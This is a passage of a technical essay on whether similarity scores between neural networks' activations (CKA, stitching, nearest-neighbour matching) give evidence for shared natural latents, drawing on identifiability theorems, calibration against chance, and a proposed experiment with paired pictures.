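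In an ordinary network, every layer before the last is like the scrambled layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, so the theorem does not cover eleven of the twelve Pythia layers that Wang and colleagues compared with Mamba's. For last layers, the theorem predicts that if two models have equal output probabilities, regressing either model's activations on the other's will give an R² of 1. CKA could still be low, because A may stretch some directions more than others.

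The diversity condition matters too. *All or None* (2024) gives an example with a two-dimensional embedding and three tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Since their first coordinates are equal, the embedding's first coordinate adds the same amount to every score and cancels out of the probabilities. A second model adds a cosine wave to that coordinate, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the two models' embeddings are not linearly related.

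*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that only the unembeddings' deviations from their average affect identifiability. In this example the deviations are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only one of the two dimensions. The other dimension could encode anything, such as the first word of the context in one model and the date in the other. Neither embedding would then determine the other, so two models can fail both standards when diversity fails.

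### Models that nearly agree

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' predictions, averaged over inputs, can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from linearly related.

In a two-dimensional example with four labels, the first model's unembeddings all have length ρ and point right, up, left and down, and each input's embedding lies within 45° of its correct label's unembedding. The second model swaps the "left" and "down" unembeddings and rotates the embeddings of inputs in those two classes by 90° to follow their labels. Every input keeps the same angle to its own label's unembedding, but its angles to the others may change.

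As ρ grows, both models put more of the probability on the correct label, so the divergence between them goes to zero, while the embeddings don't change. Two inputs on either side of the boundary between "up" and "left" have almost the same embedding in the first model. In the second model, one of these embeddings is in the same place as in the first, and the other has moved by 90°. No continuous map, linear or otherwise, can separate neighbours like this.

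Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation (SVCCA without the step that discards directions) never exceeded 0.001. Both models in such a pair can also perform well, with training loss arbitrarily close to zero, if each input has one correct label.

They also looked for the effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made the last layer two-dimensional so that they could plot it. Each class formed a cluster. The truck cluster was always next to the automobile cluster, but in one network it lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between these two networks was 0.55, though their test losses were almost identical, at 1.19 and 1.18.

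This pair illustrates the rearrangement, but not the theorem's claim about small divergences. The divergence was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, larger than any in the simulation. A classifier that gave all ten labels equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so the two networks' predictions differed considerably, even though the networks were equally good overall. Two dimensions also force the classes into a ring, where each has two neighbours. With more dimensions, a cluster for trucks could be close to automobiles, ships and horses at once.

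### What the rearrangement leaves intact

In the four-label example, the rearranged embeddings still determine each other. Given an embedding from the first model, one can identify its label by finding the nearest unembedding, then apply that label's rotation to get the second model's embedding. The second model's clusters do not overlap either, so one can undo the rotation in the same way. Each embedding therefore leaves zero bits of uncertainty about the other, so the two layers count as the same under the theorem standard and differ only under the matching standard. The map between them jumps at cluster boundaries, which the theorem standard allows.

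The same is true of the paper's explicit constructions, where each cluster rotates as a rigid body. The theorem's general conditions are looser, requiring only that each embedding keep its length and its angle to its own unembedding. Suppose two photographs of dogs lie 10° to either side of the "dog" direction, one towards "cat" and the other towards "horse". A second model may put both at the same point on the cat side. As ρ grows, the probabilities of "cat" and "horse" both vanish, so the divergence still goes to zero, but the second model's embedding no longer shows whether "cat" or "horse" was the runner-up in the first. If half of the photographs lie on each side, this loses one bit of information. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that whole layers are the same under the theorem standard either.

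The natural-latent theorem's own prediction holds in both cases. The observables here are the input and its label. When the models are nearly certain of the label, the input determines it almost completely. The label also determines itself and accounts for the whole connection between the two observables, so it is an approximate natural latent. Both models' embeddings determine the label, as the theorem predicts. The runner-up is not a redund, because someone who knows only that the label is "dog" cannot tell which side the photograph was on, so the theorem does not imply that both models will keep it.

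### Distances that give weight to unlikely labels

Two models can have a small KL divergence and still have dissimilar embeddings, because KL divergence weights each label by its probability. If one model assigns "horse" a probability of one in a million and another assigns it one in a billion, the effect on the divergence is negligible. But the log-ratio changes by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the log-ratios determine the embedding. A distance that bounds the dissimilarity of embeddings therefore has to compare log-probabilities.

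The *log-likelihood variance distance*, which Nielsen and colleagues introduce for this purpose, does so. For a label y, let ψ(y; p) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of the log-ratio between y and the reference label. The main part of the distance between two models p and p′ is the largest value, over labels, of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

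Other terms cover the reference label, swap the roles of inputs and labels, and compare the scales themselves. If the distance is at most ε and some conditions similar to diversity hold, the embeddings' dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. Nielsen and colleagues measure this dissimilarity from 0 to 1, after multiplying each embedding by its own Lᵀ, so the choice of coordinates does not affect it.

Since 1 is the worst possible value, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For two dimensions that threshold is 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had an ε of about 1.55. For an embedding of 768 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.00065. Similarity seems to follow the distance more closely than the bound requires. On small classification problems with artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those with over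 90% accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another in this distance, and their representations were more similar.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this with something simpler. A *logit* is a token's score before the softmax. After shifting each model's logits to average zero for every input, they take the squared difference between the two models' logits, add it up over labels and average it over inputs. If d is the square root of the result, the mean canonical correlation is at least

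$$1-\frac{d^2}{M\,\mu_M}$$

where μ_M is the M-th largest variance among the principal components of the first model's logits. The bound is weak if the model barely uses one of its dimensions.

If no label's probability ever falls below some τ, d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. In practice, no two language models will be close enough for the bound to be useful.

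The 2026 paper also reports experiments on distillation, training a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs. One experiment used artificial pictures of birds in 33 classes, each picture generated with a particular attribute such as crest colour. The teacher's ten-dimensional embedding encoded both class and attribute linearly. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the pictures well, but a linear probe recovered the attribute from their embeddings barely more often than chance (3%). For students trained to match logits, the probe came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher, although these students classified the pictures somewhat less accurately.

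The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise KL divergence, which complicates the apparent agreement between these trained networks and the theory. The experiment therefore shows that training to minimise KL divergence loses the attribute, but not whether a student that was close to the teacher in KL divergence would lose it too. A linear probe also cannot distinguish an attribute that has disappeared from one that has changed form.

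The natural-latent theorem would not have predicted that the students keep the attribute. Some students named a bird's class well but hardly encoded the attribute, so the class evidently contains little information about it, and the attribute is not a redund over picture and class. Linear identifiability predicts that students keep the attribute if their logits match the teacher's exactly. The teacher had learned the attribute separately, and small differences in the teacher's logits for wrong classes gave the students some information about it.

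### Fifty bits apart, a million bits of difference

The natural-latent theorems also have difficulty with approximate agreement. They assume identical distributions, and Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that one cannot simply replace this premise with a small KL divergence. His counterexample is a channel that carries a message of a million random bits, where X₁ is the message sent and X₂ is the channel's output. X₂ equals X₁ if the channel works, and is a million random bits unrelated to X₁ if it is broken.

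Alice thinks the channel works, Bob thinks it is broken, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their beliefs is about 50 bits in either direction, because it would take that much evidence to convince either of them of the other's view.

For Alice, the message X₁ is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, and X₂ determines it unless the channel is broken, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent. Either variable trivially determines it, and it leaves unexplained only the mutual information between X₁ and X₂, which is tiny under his beliefs. Although all the errors are below a billionth of a bit, Alice's latent contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none.

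A longer message can make the gap between the latents arbitrarily large relative to the divergence. But the errors stay small only if the mixing probability is far below one over the message length, so the divergence must also grow, though only logarithmically. The counterexample therefore does not cover agents who differ by a fraction of a bit, unlike the result of Nielsen and colleagues, where the divergence goes to zero. However, a difference of 50 bits between language models is not unusual, since 0.05 bits per token adds up to 50 bits over a thousand tokens.

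One commenter on the post doubted that there was anything to fix. In the commenter's example, neuroscientists have two competing theories for predicting brain activity, and a short paper reports an experiment that settles the matter. The paper may contain few bits compared with the complexity of a brain, but it should change the researchers' concepts. The commenter also argued that the size of such an update depends on how the information arrives, since the same change of mind could come from the raw data, the paper, or a glance at the abstract. Another reader expected sudden changes of this kind, like phase changes in physics, but would be more comfortable if they were rare.

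The objection is right about Alice and Bob. They disagree about whether the channel works, so it is reasonable that only one of them has a use for the message as a summary. But the objection does not repair the theorem. To apply the theorem to two trained networks, we would have to know that they don't disagree in this way, and the KL divergence cannot establish that.

Another reply was that sensible agents would keep the two hypotheses separate and assign each a probability, instead of looking for one latent for the mixture. This suggests a latent that Alice and Bob can share, which equals the message if X₁ and X₂ match and is blank otherwise. It is an approximate natural latent for both of them, with errors below 10⁻¹² bits. They have the same concept but disagree about how often it applies, since Alice expects the latent to nearly always contain the message and Bob expects it to nearly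 always be blank.

If Alice and Bob are softmax models with enough dimensions to represent their beliefs exactly, a linear map relates their embeddings exactly. No one could build models that large, but their log-ratios are easy to calculate. The log-ratio between the string that matches X₁ and any other string is 1,000,050 bits for Alice and 999,950 for Bob. The log-ratio between any two non-matching strings is zero for both, so one model's logits are a constant multiple of the other's. Bob's embedding holds all million bits because his prediction still depends slightly on every one of them. A matching study would therefore find a perfect match between two models whose approximate natural latents differ by a million bits, the reverse of the result for the rearranged clusters.

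### What resampling recovers

Wentworth's post also gives a weaker positive result, using a construction from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Each agent draws a fresh value of X₁ from its distribution given X₂, and a fresh value of X₂ from its distribution given X₁. Together, these two values are the agent's latent. Alice's latent will nearly always be two copies of the message, and Bob's will nearly always be noise. The information that the two latents carry about the observables still differs by about a million bits.

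But Alice and Bob nearly agree about what each value of the latent would imply. If the latent contains a million-bit string that matches the message, Bob will also conclude that the channel probably works. On average, the distributions they assign to the observables given the latent differ by only about 100 bits.

An addendum from July 2024 generalises part of this to any two distributions P and Q over n observables. It compares how the two agents would generate the latent Λ from the same observables:

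$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(\Lambda\mid X)\,\|\,Q(\Lambda\mid X)\big)\Big]\;\le\; n\,D_{KL}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big)$$

The proof bounds the contribution of each of the n fresh values. Each value depends only on the other observables, so its contribution is the divergence between the two agents' predictions of one observable from the rest. By the chain rule, this is at most the divergence between their full distributions, so the total is at most n times that divergence. For Alice and Bob, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits.

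Wentworth called the bound mediocre because of the factor n, though dividing the world into a few large observables keeps that factor small. The bound also applies to a weaker property than the theorem standard requires, because these latents contain noise of their own. 100 bits is more than the total entropy of most concepts that people have words for.

### One distribution for both models

Another solution the post suggests is to formulate the theory around a single true distribution and ask whether each agent's latent is approximately natural under it. This suits language models well because researchers run both models on the same text. The text can supply the distribution, so the models' own distributions don't have to match.

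The price is that an embedding mediates exactly only under its own model's predictions. Under the distribution of the text, it may miss something in the context that would have helped to predict the next token. However, a model's loss limits how much it can miss. Measure the loss in bits per token. It can never be lower on average than H(X₂|X₁), the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal reader of the context. The excess above this floor consists of the information that the embedding fails to carry, which is the mediation error, and the cost of using the embedding badly. Neither part can be negative, so

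$$I\big(X_1;X_2\mid f(X_1)\big)\;\le\;\text{loss}-H(X_2\mid X_1)$$

Substituting this into the inequality between mediators and redunds gives a prediction for any redund Λ′:

$$H\big(\Lambda'\mid f(X_1)\big)\;\le\;\big[\text{loss}-H(X_2\mid X_1)\big]+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$$

If a model's loss on the English and Russian corpus is 0.05 bits above the lowest possible loss, and the text switches alphabet as rarely as before, the model's last layer leaves at most 0.061 bits of uncertainty about the next alphabet, out of one bit. Two models that predict well must therefore both encode the alphabet, whatever the KL divergence between them. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so researchers would have to estimate how far a model's loss is above it.

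The bound is much less useful for rare concepts. In the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, 128 of 32,768 features are active at each position, so the average feature is active at one position in 256. The on/off state of such a feature has an entropy of about 0.037 bits, so a model with an excess loss of 0.05 bits could lack the feature completely without violating the bound, even if the feature were a perfect redund.

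## What matching results show about natural latents

People draw four kinds of conclusion about natural abstractions from activation-matching studies. Some treat a match between two networks as a sign that both hold a natural latent, and some treat a missing match as a sign that there is none. Others look at whether similarity rises as models get larger and better. They count a rise in favour of the natural abstraction hypothesis and a flat trend against it.

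All four conclusions are justified only if the score reflects more than chance and the match, or lack of one, concerns the concept at issue. Even then, two networks may match because they are similar learners, which would be little evidence about the structure of the world.

### Scores that unrelated layers can reach

On a finite sample of inputs, two layers that have nothing to do with each other will still have a CKA above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out how far above. Suppose one layer has d_X neurons, the other has d_Y, and all of them are independent with a variance of 1. In a sample of n inputs, the measured covariance between any two neurons will miss zero by about 1/√(n−1). CKA's numerator adds up the squares of all these covariances, and on average the total is

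$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\widehat{\Sigma}_{XY}\|_F^2=\frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

Two layers of Gaussian noise with d neurons each score about d/(n + d) on n inputs, after division by the layers' own norms. With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Real activations have most of their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but wider networks will still tend to get higher scores. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k neighbours has a chance level of k/(n−1) at any width.

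Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best score, as the original Platonic experiments did. For Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 12 and 24 blocks, the reported score would be the best of 288. The highest of many chance scores is well above a typical one, so deeper models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score was higher between two 128-layer models than between two 2-layer models.

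Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. One shuffles the inputs for one of the models, so that activations for unrelated inputs end up side by side, and computes the score again. After many shuffles, let τ be the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a raw score s is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes zero. A researcher who reports the best of many layer pairs must shuffle the inputs the same way for every layer and record the best score from each shuffle. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best leaves some of the inflation.

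A positive calibrated score shows only that the two networks are related in some way. Two untrained networks would usually get a positive score if they received the same photographs, because random weights preserve much of the similarity between images.

A real match can also fail the test. In the four-coin example, R contains an exact copy of P's only neuron, but the true CKA between R and P is 0.01 because R's other neuron has much more variance. With 100 random inputs, the threshold would be about 0.04 and the pair's CKA would average about 0.02, so the pair would fail about nine times in ten. With 1,000 inputs, it would pass. R and V, which each lack a bit that the other has, would pass easily with either number of inputs.

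### The Platonic trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which depends on how well the best rotation fits one space onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which supplied the main evidence for the original claim, it stayed near 0.85.

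They describe the convergence in overall geometry as largely gone. A correlation of 0.45 would be informative in a large sample, but the 204 pairs reuse the same few language models from three families, so it is hard to conclude much from it. These language models date from 2022 and 2023 and are all much less capable than current ones.

The same pattern appeared with video models, although neighbourhood agreement rose clearly with language ability only for the two largest. A version of CKA that treats only very close inputs as similar showed no agreement after calibration. The models' representations apparently match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

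Based on this, the three researchers propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Two spaces with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the converse doesn't hold, so the new hypothesis is weaker than the old one and compatible with it. They add that similarity has no ground-truth scale, and that they report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence but don't claim to prove it.

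The loss of the CKA trend matters less for natural latents than one might expect, because the theorem standard ignores stretching and every other one-to-one recoding. Two networks can therefore hold the same latent in spaces with quite different geometry. A recoding can also scramble neighbours, so in principle the neighbourhood score is no closer to the theorem standard. Its advantage is that its trend is probably real.

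### Which features produce a match

A score well above chance can come from features unrelated to the concept of interest. Cloos and colleagues derive how much a score drops when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset. If a dataset has two components with 90% and 10% of the variance and noise replaces the smaller one, CKA is still 0.99 because it squares the variances. Normalised Bures similarity, which adds up the variances without squaring them, is 0.90. The angular Procrustes score, which rescales the angle whose cosine is the Bures score, is 0.71. If the smaller component carried the concept, the altered data have lost it completely despite these scores.

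A good score is therefore hard to define. Cloos and colleagues optimised random data to resemble recordings from five experiments on monkeys, and noted the score at which a decoder could extract 90% as much information about the task from the artificial data as from the recordings. For one set of recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes alone, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for another. When they compared the recordings with networks trained on similar tasks, the networks that scored as most like the brain also differed between measures.

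In trained networks, the features with the most variance are often the simplest, as in the network that was equally accurate on one linear and one non-linear feature. In a version of that experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the linear feature was the value of one of 32 inputs, and the non-linear feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. A linear decoder could read the linear feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so two such networks would partly match before any training.

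The difference in variance does not mean that the networks relied more on the easy feature. The researchers could flip a network's answer about one feature, without changing its answer about the other, by adding a vector to the activations, and a smaller vector was enough to flip the answer about the hard feature. The difference in variance arises partly because networks learn easy features first and partly because they can represent a hard feature in several ways. It disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the inputs relevant to it.

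The bias also affects similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on exactly the same hard task did not look very similar under RSA. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

The natural latents for these networks depend on the choice of observables. If the observables are the inputs and the correct answers, the answers are an exact natural latent, for the same reason that a classifier's label was. Every network that has learned the task holds this latent, yet RSA largely misses the hard part of it. If the observables are instead two halves of the inputs, the easy feature is not a redund, because it is in a single input and the half without that input gives no information about it. The easy feature would still dominate the RSA score. So even within one experiment, a natural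 latent can produce little match, and a strong match can come from a feature that isn't a natural latent.

Simple features do not always account for the most variance in a network's activations. In ordinary convolutional networks that reported several properties of a pictured object, the object's colour, which any single pixel reveals, accounted for the most. In ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, shape accounted for the most, although these networks also learned colour first. Colour is a redund over patches of the object for both kinds of network. How much a redund contributes to a similarity score can therefore depend on the architecture, even when the pictures and the task are the same.

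### Stitching networks with nothing in common

Model stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's activations, can also be misleading. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that a network can use activations from a network trained for an unrelated task, and even random noise.

Smith and colleagues began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to classify by shape and ignore colour, and another had learned the reverse. They passed the colour network's activations through a small trainable layer into the remaining layers of the shape network. The combination classified the coloured digits more accurately than the shape network did alone, so the two networks would count as compatible by the usual criterion.

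They count this as a failure of the test, because the two networks rely on different cues. Under the theorem standard, the verdict could be the opposite. On these pictures, the background (X₁) and the written shape (X₂) each determine the digit's class, and once the class is known, the background gives no further information about the shape. The class is therefore a natural latent, and both networks encode it. The networks would disagree on pictures where colour and shape conflict, but a collection with random backgrounds has a different distribution, in which background and shape are independent.

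The next experiments are harder to defend. Smith and colleagues took a network trained only on plain patches of colour, connected it to a network trained on grey digits, and trained the connecting layer on the colour patches. The combined network reached 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. They then replaced the first network with ten random vectors, one per class, with added noise, and again found full compatibility. When they passed photographs of ten kinds of object through a network trained on photographs and into the final layer of a network trained on birdsong, accuracy was 88.4%, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on birdsong.

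The networks in these experiments agree because the connecting layer learns from labels. A linear map with an added constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets, as long as the centres are linearly independent. Smith and colleagues connected a network to itself so that it classified each digit as the next one up. Red corresponds to zero only because the experimenter decides that it should, and the networks could pass the test with any of the 3.6 million ways of pairing ten colours with ten digits.

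Smith and colleagues reject the idea that their networks reached a shared understanding of reality. They think well-separated clusters are enough to explain the result, and accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the random vectors. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports the same weakness in other versions of the test. It proposes testing compatibility in both directions, but notes that there is no "oracle" for functional similarity to check the result against.

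CKA and the nearest-neighbour score escape this particular objection, because they pair activations by input and use no labels.

### From a match to a natural latent

Even if a match is real and concerns the right concept, whether it shows anything about natural latents depends on the two networks' inputs. If both receive X₁, their activations are functions of X₁, so agreement between them cannot show that X₂ determines anything. Most studies that compare two vision models or two language models are of this kind.

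Matches between networks that receive different observables are more informative. Suppose a vision model receives a picture, X₁, and a language model receives its caption, X₂. If some function of the first model's activation always equals some function of the second's, then either the picture or the caption alone is enough to compute their common value. This value is a redund by definition, so every mediator between pictures and captions must contain it. Good agreement between models with different inputs is therefore evidence for one of the two conditions on a natural latent.

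Matched features meet the redundancy condition only if they agree very closely. If two yes-or-no features are each active half the time and correlate at 0.74, the average that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba, knowing one still leaves 0.56 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. Mediation, the other condition, requires a separate check. If a picture and its caption both include trees, snow and a mountain, "trees" may be fully recoverable from either one but doesn't account for the snow and mountain they also share.

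A missing match cannot show that there is no natural latent, because whether a latent is natural depends only on how the observables vary together. No network can change that. If a latent Λ is known to be a redund and a network's activations f(X₁) lack it, one learns something about the network. Rearranging the inequality between mediators and redunds gives

$$I\big(X_1;X_2\mid f(X_1)\big)\;\ge\;H\big(\Lambda\mid f(X_1)\big)-H(\Lambda\mid X_1)-H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$$

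For the network V, which leaves C completely unknown, the right side is one bit, so V must leave at least one bit of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained.

To use this, one has to show that the network lacks the latent, and a low score doesn't show that. The latent may have little variance, as C does in R, or take a form that linear maps cannot recover, as in Q. A dictionary feature may have no match because another random seed would have produced a different dictionary. Two classifiers may hold the same information in clusters that no continuous map can align. When stitching fails, there may be no suitable map, or training may not have found it, as Smith and colleagues point out.

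Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer can compute a function correctly even though its internal values have no visible relation to the quantities involved.

Even conclusive proof that one system lacks an abstraction found in another would be weak evidence against the broad hypothesis. Its central claim, as Chan, Lang and Jenner formulate it, is that most cognitive systems learn *subsets* of the same abstractions. This allows one system to track a gear's rotation and another its temperature. Strong evidence against the claim would require many systems, each with abstractions that hardly any other system uses.

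### Similar learners or a shared world

Two networks might also converge on a concept because they are similar learners. The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, proposed on the forum LessWrong, develops this idea by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to move fast through water without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine; squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different. On this view, learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they learn. If their architectures or training goals differ, they may arrive at different abstractions.

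The proposal's main example comes from image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a change too faint for a person to notice can make them label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain gained a dark outline, and the white of the cloud became snow. How well the classifiers matched human concepts therefore depended on their design. Both kinds label ordinary photographs as people do, so a matching study that used only such photographs could easily miss the difference.

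Someone who accepts this can grant every matching result in the literature and still doubt that the shared concepts are summaries that come from the world itself, because both hypotheses predict that similar learners will agree.

One commenter replied that the contrast is overdrawn. Wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow flight under certain conditions, so the convergence and the laws are aspects of the same phenomenon. The pressure on a network to predict its data likewise comes from regularities in the data, which come from the world. Another commenter expected the amount of convergence to vary with the environment. A system trained on chess has few good ways to divide its world into concepts, while one that learns a complex strategy game has many, and which ones it finds may depend on the path its learning takes.

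The reply about wings is right for natural latents in the strict sense. Their definition refers only to the observables, so if two networks share a natural latent because what each has learned is a good mediator, the world's structure does explain the match. This is compatible with the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which includes natural latents as one source of convergence. But not all the pressures on a network come from the world. The ResNets and the ordinary convolutional networks were given the same pictures, yet different properties accounted for the most variance in each type. The order in which a network learns features under gradient descent also affects their variance, and most networks in matching studies are trained by gradient descent.

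Human choices also bias the data as a sample of the world. A critic of all the convergence hypotheses points out that photographs, satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed, at scales that people chose. Adding more such datasets broadens the sample, but two models trained on all of them would still share a human selection. A natural latent over that data may be real and still not predict what a learner with other senses would find.

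### How published arguments use matching results

Wentworth and Lorell open *Natural Latents* with the claim that there is "ample empirical evidence" of convergence among people, between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, and that convergence seems to be largely the default. For people, they argue that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is too few to single out one meaning among all possible ones, so the child must have already narrowed down the candidates. This argument doesn't depend on a similarity score and is fairly persuasive about people. But babies also have the same basic brain structure, the same senses and similar environments, so the argument doesn't show how much of the convergence comes from the world and how much from the learner.

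For AI systems, the paper cites the success of grafting and merging networks, along with the Platonic results. Grafting parts of one network onto another is close to stitching, and Smith and colleagues have shown how little a successful stitch can require. Merged models have usually been copies of the same base model, so they may agree because of their shared starting weights. The Platonic evidence has held up better because the neighbourhood trend survives calibration and involves models with different inputs. But it supports only the claim that networks agree about which inputs are similar. Inferring common latents from this agreement requires the further premise that it comes from a variable that each input determines.

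In a second case, from chemistry, researchers at MIT compared nearly sixty scientific models that represent matter in different formats, including strings of characters, graphs, and arrangements of atoms in space. They found that the models' representations of small molecules were highly aligned, and that models of the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. One forum user called this useful evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but admitted to not following the research and not knowing how much weight to give it.

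The convergence among models of atomic forces is weak evidence, because these models all learn to predict the same physical quantities, typically from the same kind of quantum-mechanical calculation. The agreement across formats is more interesting. A string and a spatial arrangement both determine which atoms a molecule contains and how they are bonded. Once the bonds are known, the order in which the string lists the atoms gives little further information about the molecule's shape, so the pattern of bonds is a plausible natural latent over the two formats. But both formats also determine the number of atoms, and almost any model probably represents large and small molecules differently. A score for whole layers cannot separate a match on bonds from a match on size. The score should also be calibrated for layer width, since better models are often wider.

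Chan, Lang and Jenner are more cautious, and call the evidence from neural networks mixed. In support, they note that different vision networks often have highly correlated neurons and learn to classify examples in a similar order. They also suggest that two networks are in some sense learning the same features of the world, because researchers can often align their representations. This inference is weaker if fitting the alignment required labels, since the fit itself may then have supplied the correspondence.

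Some of their negative evidence relies on the same kind of unsupported inference in reverse. They cite work by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) on networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of adding hours on a clock. Different networks learned different internal representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. This is good evidence against the strong form of the universality hypothesis, which predicts that the same features will recur. It is not evidence about the natural latent over questions and answers, which is the answer itself and which every network that solves the task can output.

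Their list also includes a study in which separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. This study is more relevant to the theorems. Models that give different answers on new inputs do not agree about the observables, so the theorems' first premise fails for them.

### When a match changes the odds

A match between two networks can be evidence that they share a natural latent without confirming it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the match would be if the networks shared the latent than if they didn't. For example, two networks trained on similar photographs will nearly always show some calibrated similarity. If the probability of this is 95% with a shared natural latent and 90% without one, observing it raises the probability of a shared latent from 50% to about 51%.

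Now suppose a researcher names a concept in advance, finds that it matches between networks with different inputs and training goals, and finds no match for control concepts of similar variance. If this result has a probability of 60% when the networks share a natural latent and 15% when they don't, it raises the probability of a shared latent from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but this result deserves more weight than the first because it has fewer other explanations.

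The same reasoning applies to trends. Someone might think that similarity has an 80% chance of rising with scale if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. If they start with 50% credence in the hypothesis, a rise should move them to 57%, and no rise should move them to 33%. Anyone who counts a rise as support must therefore count its absence as evidence against the hypothesis.

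The 80% is hard to justify because the hypothesis does not predict how any particular score will change. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for the same natural latent and m neurons for other things that the two do not share, all independent and with equal variance. Their CKA is 1/(1 + m). If larger networks learn more of these unshared neurons, CKA falls from 0.5 with one in each network to 0.09 with ten, even though both networks still encode the latent perfectly. The theorems allow this because they do not limit what else a mediator may contain. A flat or falling CKA would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis, even after calibration.

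A flat matching score would be stronger evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis if the score measured named concepts and allowed for differences in form, and if the hypothesis's supporters had said beforehand what they expected. In a forum discussion of the hypothesis, one participant asked what would be strong evidence against it if examples of systems that had not converged did not count. Without an answer, it is also hard to say how strongly a rising score would support the hypothesis.

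The calibrated neighbourhood trend probably justifies modestly more confidence that capable networks converge, mainly because pictures and captions are very different inputs. It is much weaker evidence that they converge on redundant information. Gröger and colleagues compared lists of neighbours and did not look for a latent behind them, and they leave open why networks agree on neighbourhoods but not on overall geometry.

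## Testing both standards on the same networks

No published experiment appears to have measured mediation and redundancy errors for a concept taken from a trained network. Theorists have calculated these errors for coins, dice and normal distributions, while matching studies compare activations without dividing the inputs into observables. One experiment could measure the errors and compare activations on the same networks, using mostly existing methods. The main difficulties are deciding how flexible a translation between networks may be and estimating information in activations with hundreds of dimensions.

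### An experiment with pairs of pictures

A first version should use artificial data, so that the researcher knows the correct answer. Suppose a computer draws pairs of pictures, X₁ and X₂, with one object in each. It picks one of eight colours at random for both objects, then chooses the shape, position and background independently for each picture. Either picture alone reveals the colour, and the two share no other information, so the colour is an exact natural latent of 3 bits.

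The two networks can have any architecture and training. Neither has to be a generative model, because the known distribution of the pairs can serve for both. The experiment has five steps:

1. Extract a candidate latent from each network. The researcher records activations for many first pictures, sorts them automatically into eight clusters, and uses the cluster number as the latent. A dictionary feature, on or off, would also do. A probe trained on colour labels is less suitable, because two such probes may agree even if neither network groups pictures by colour.
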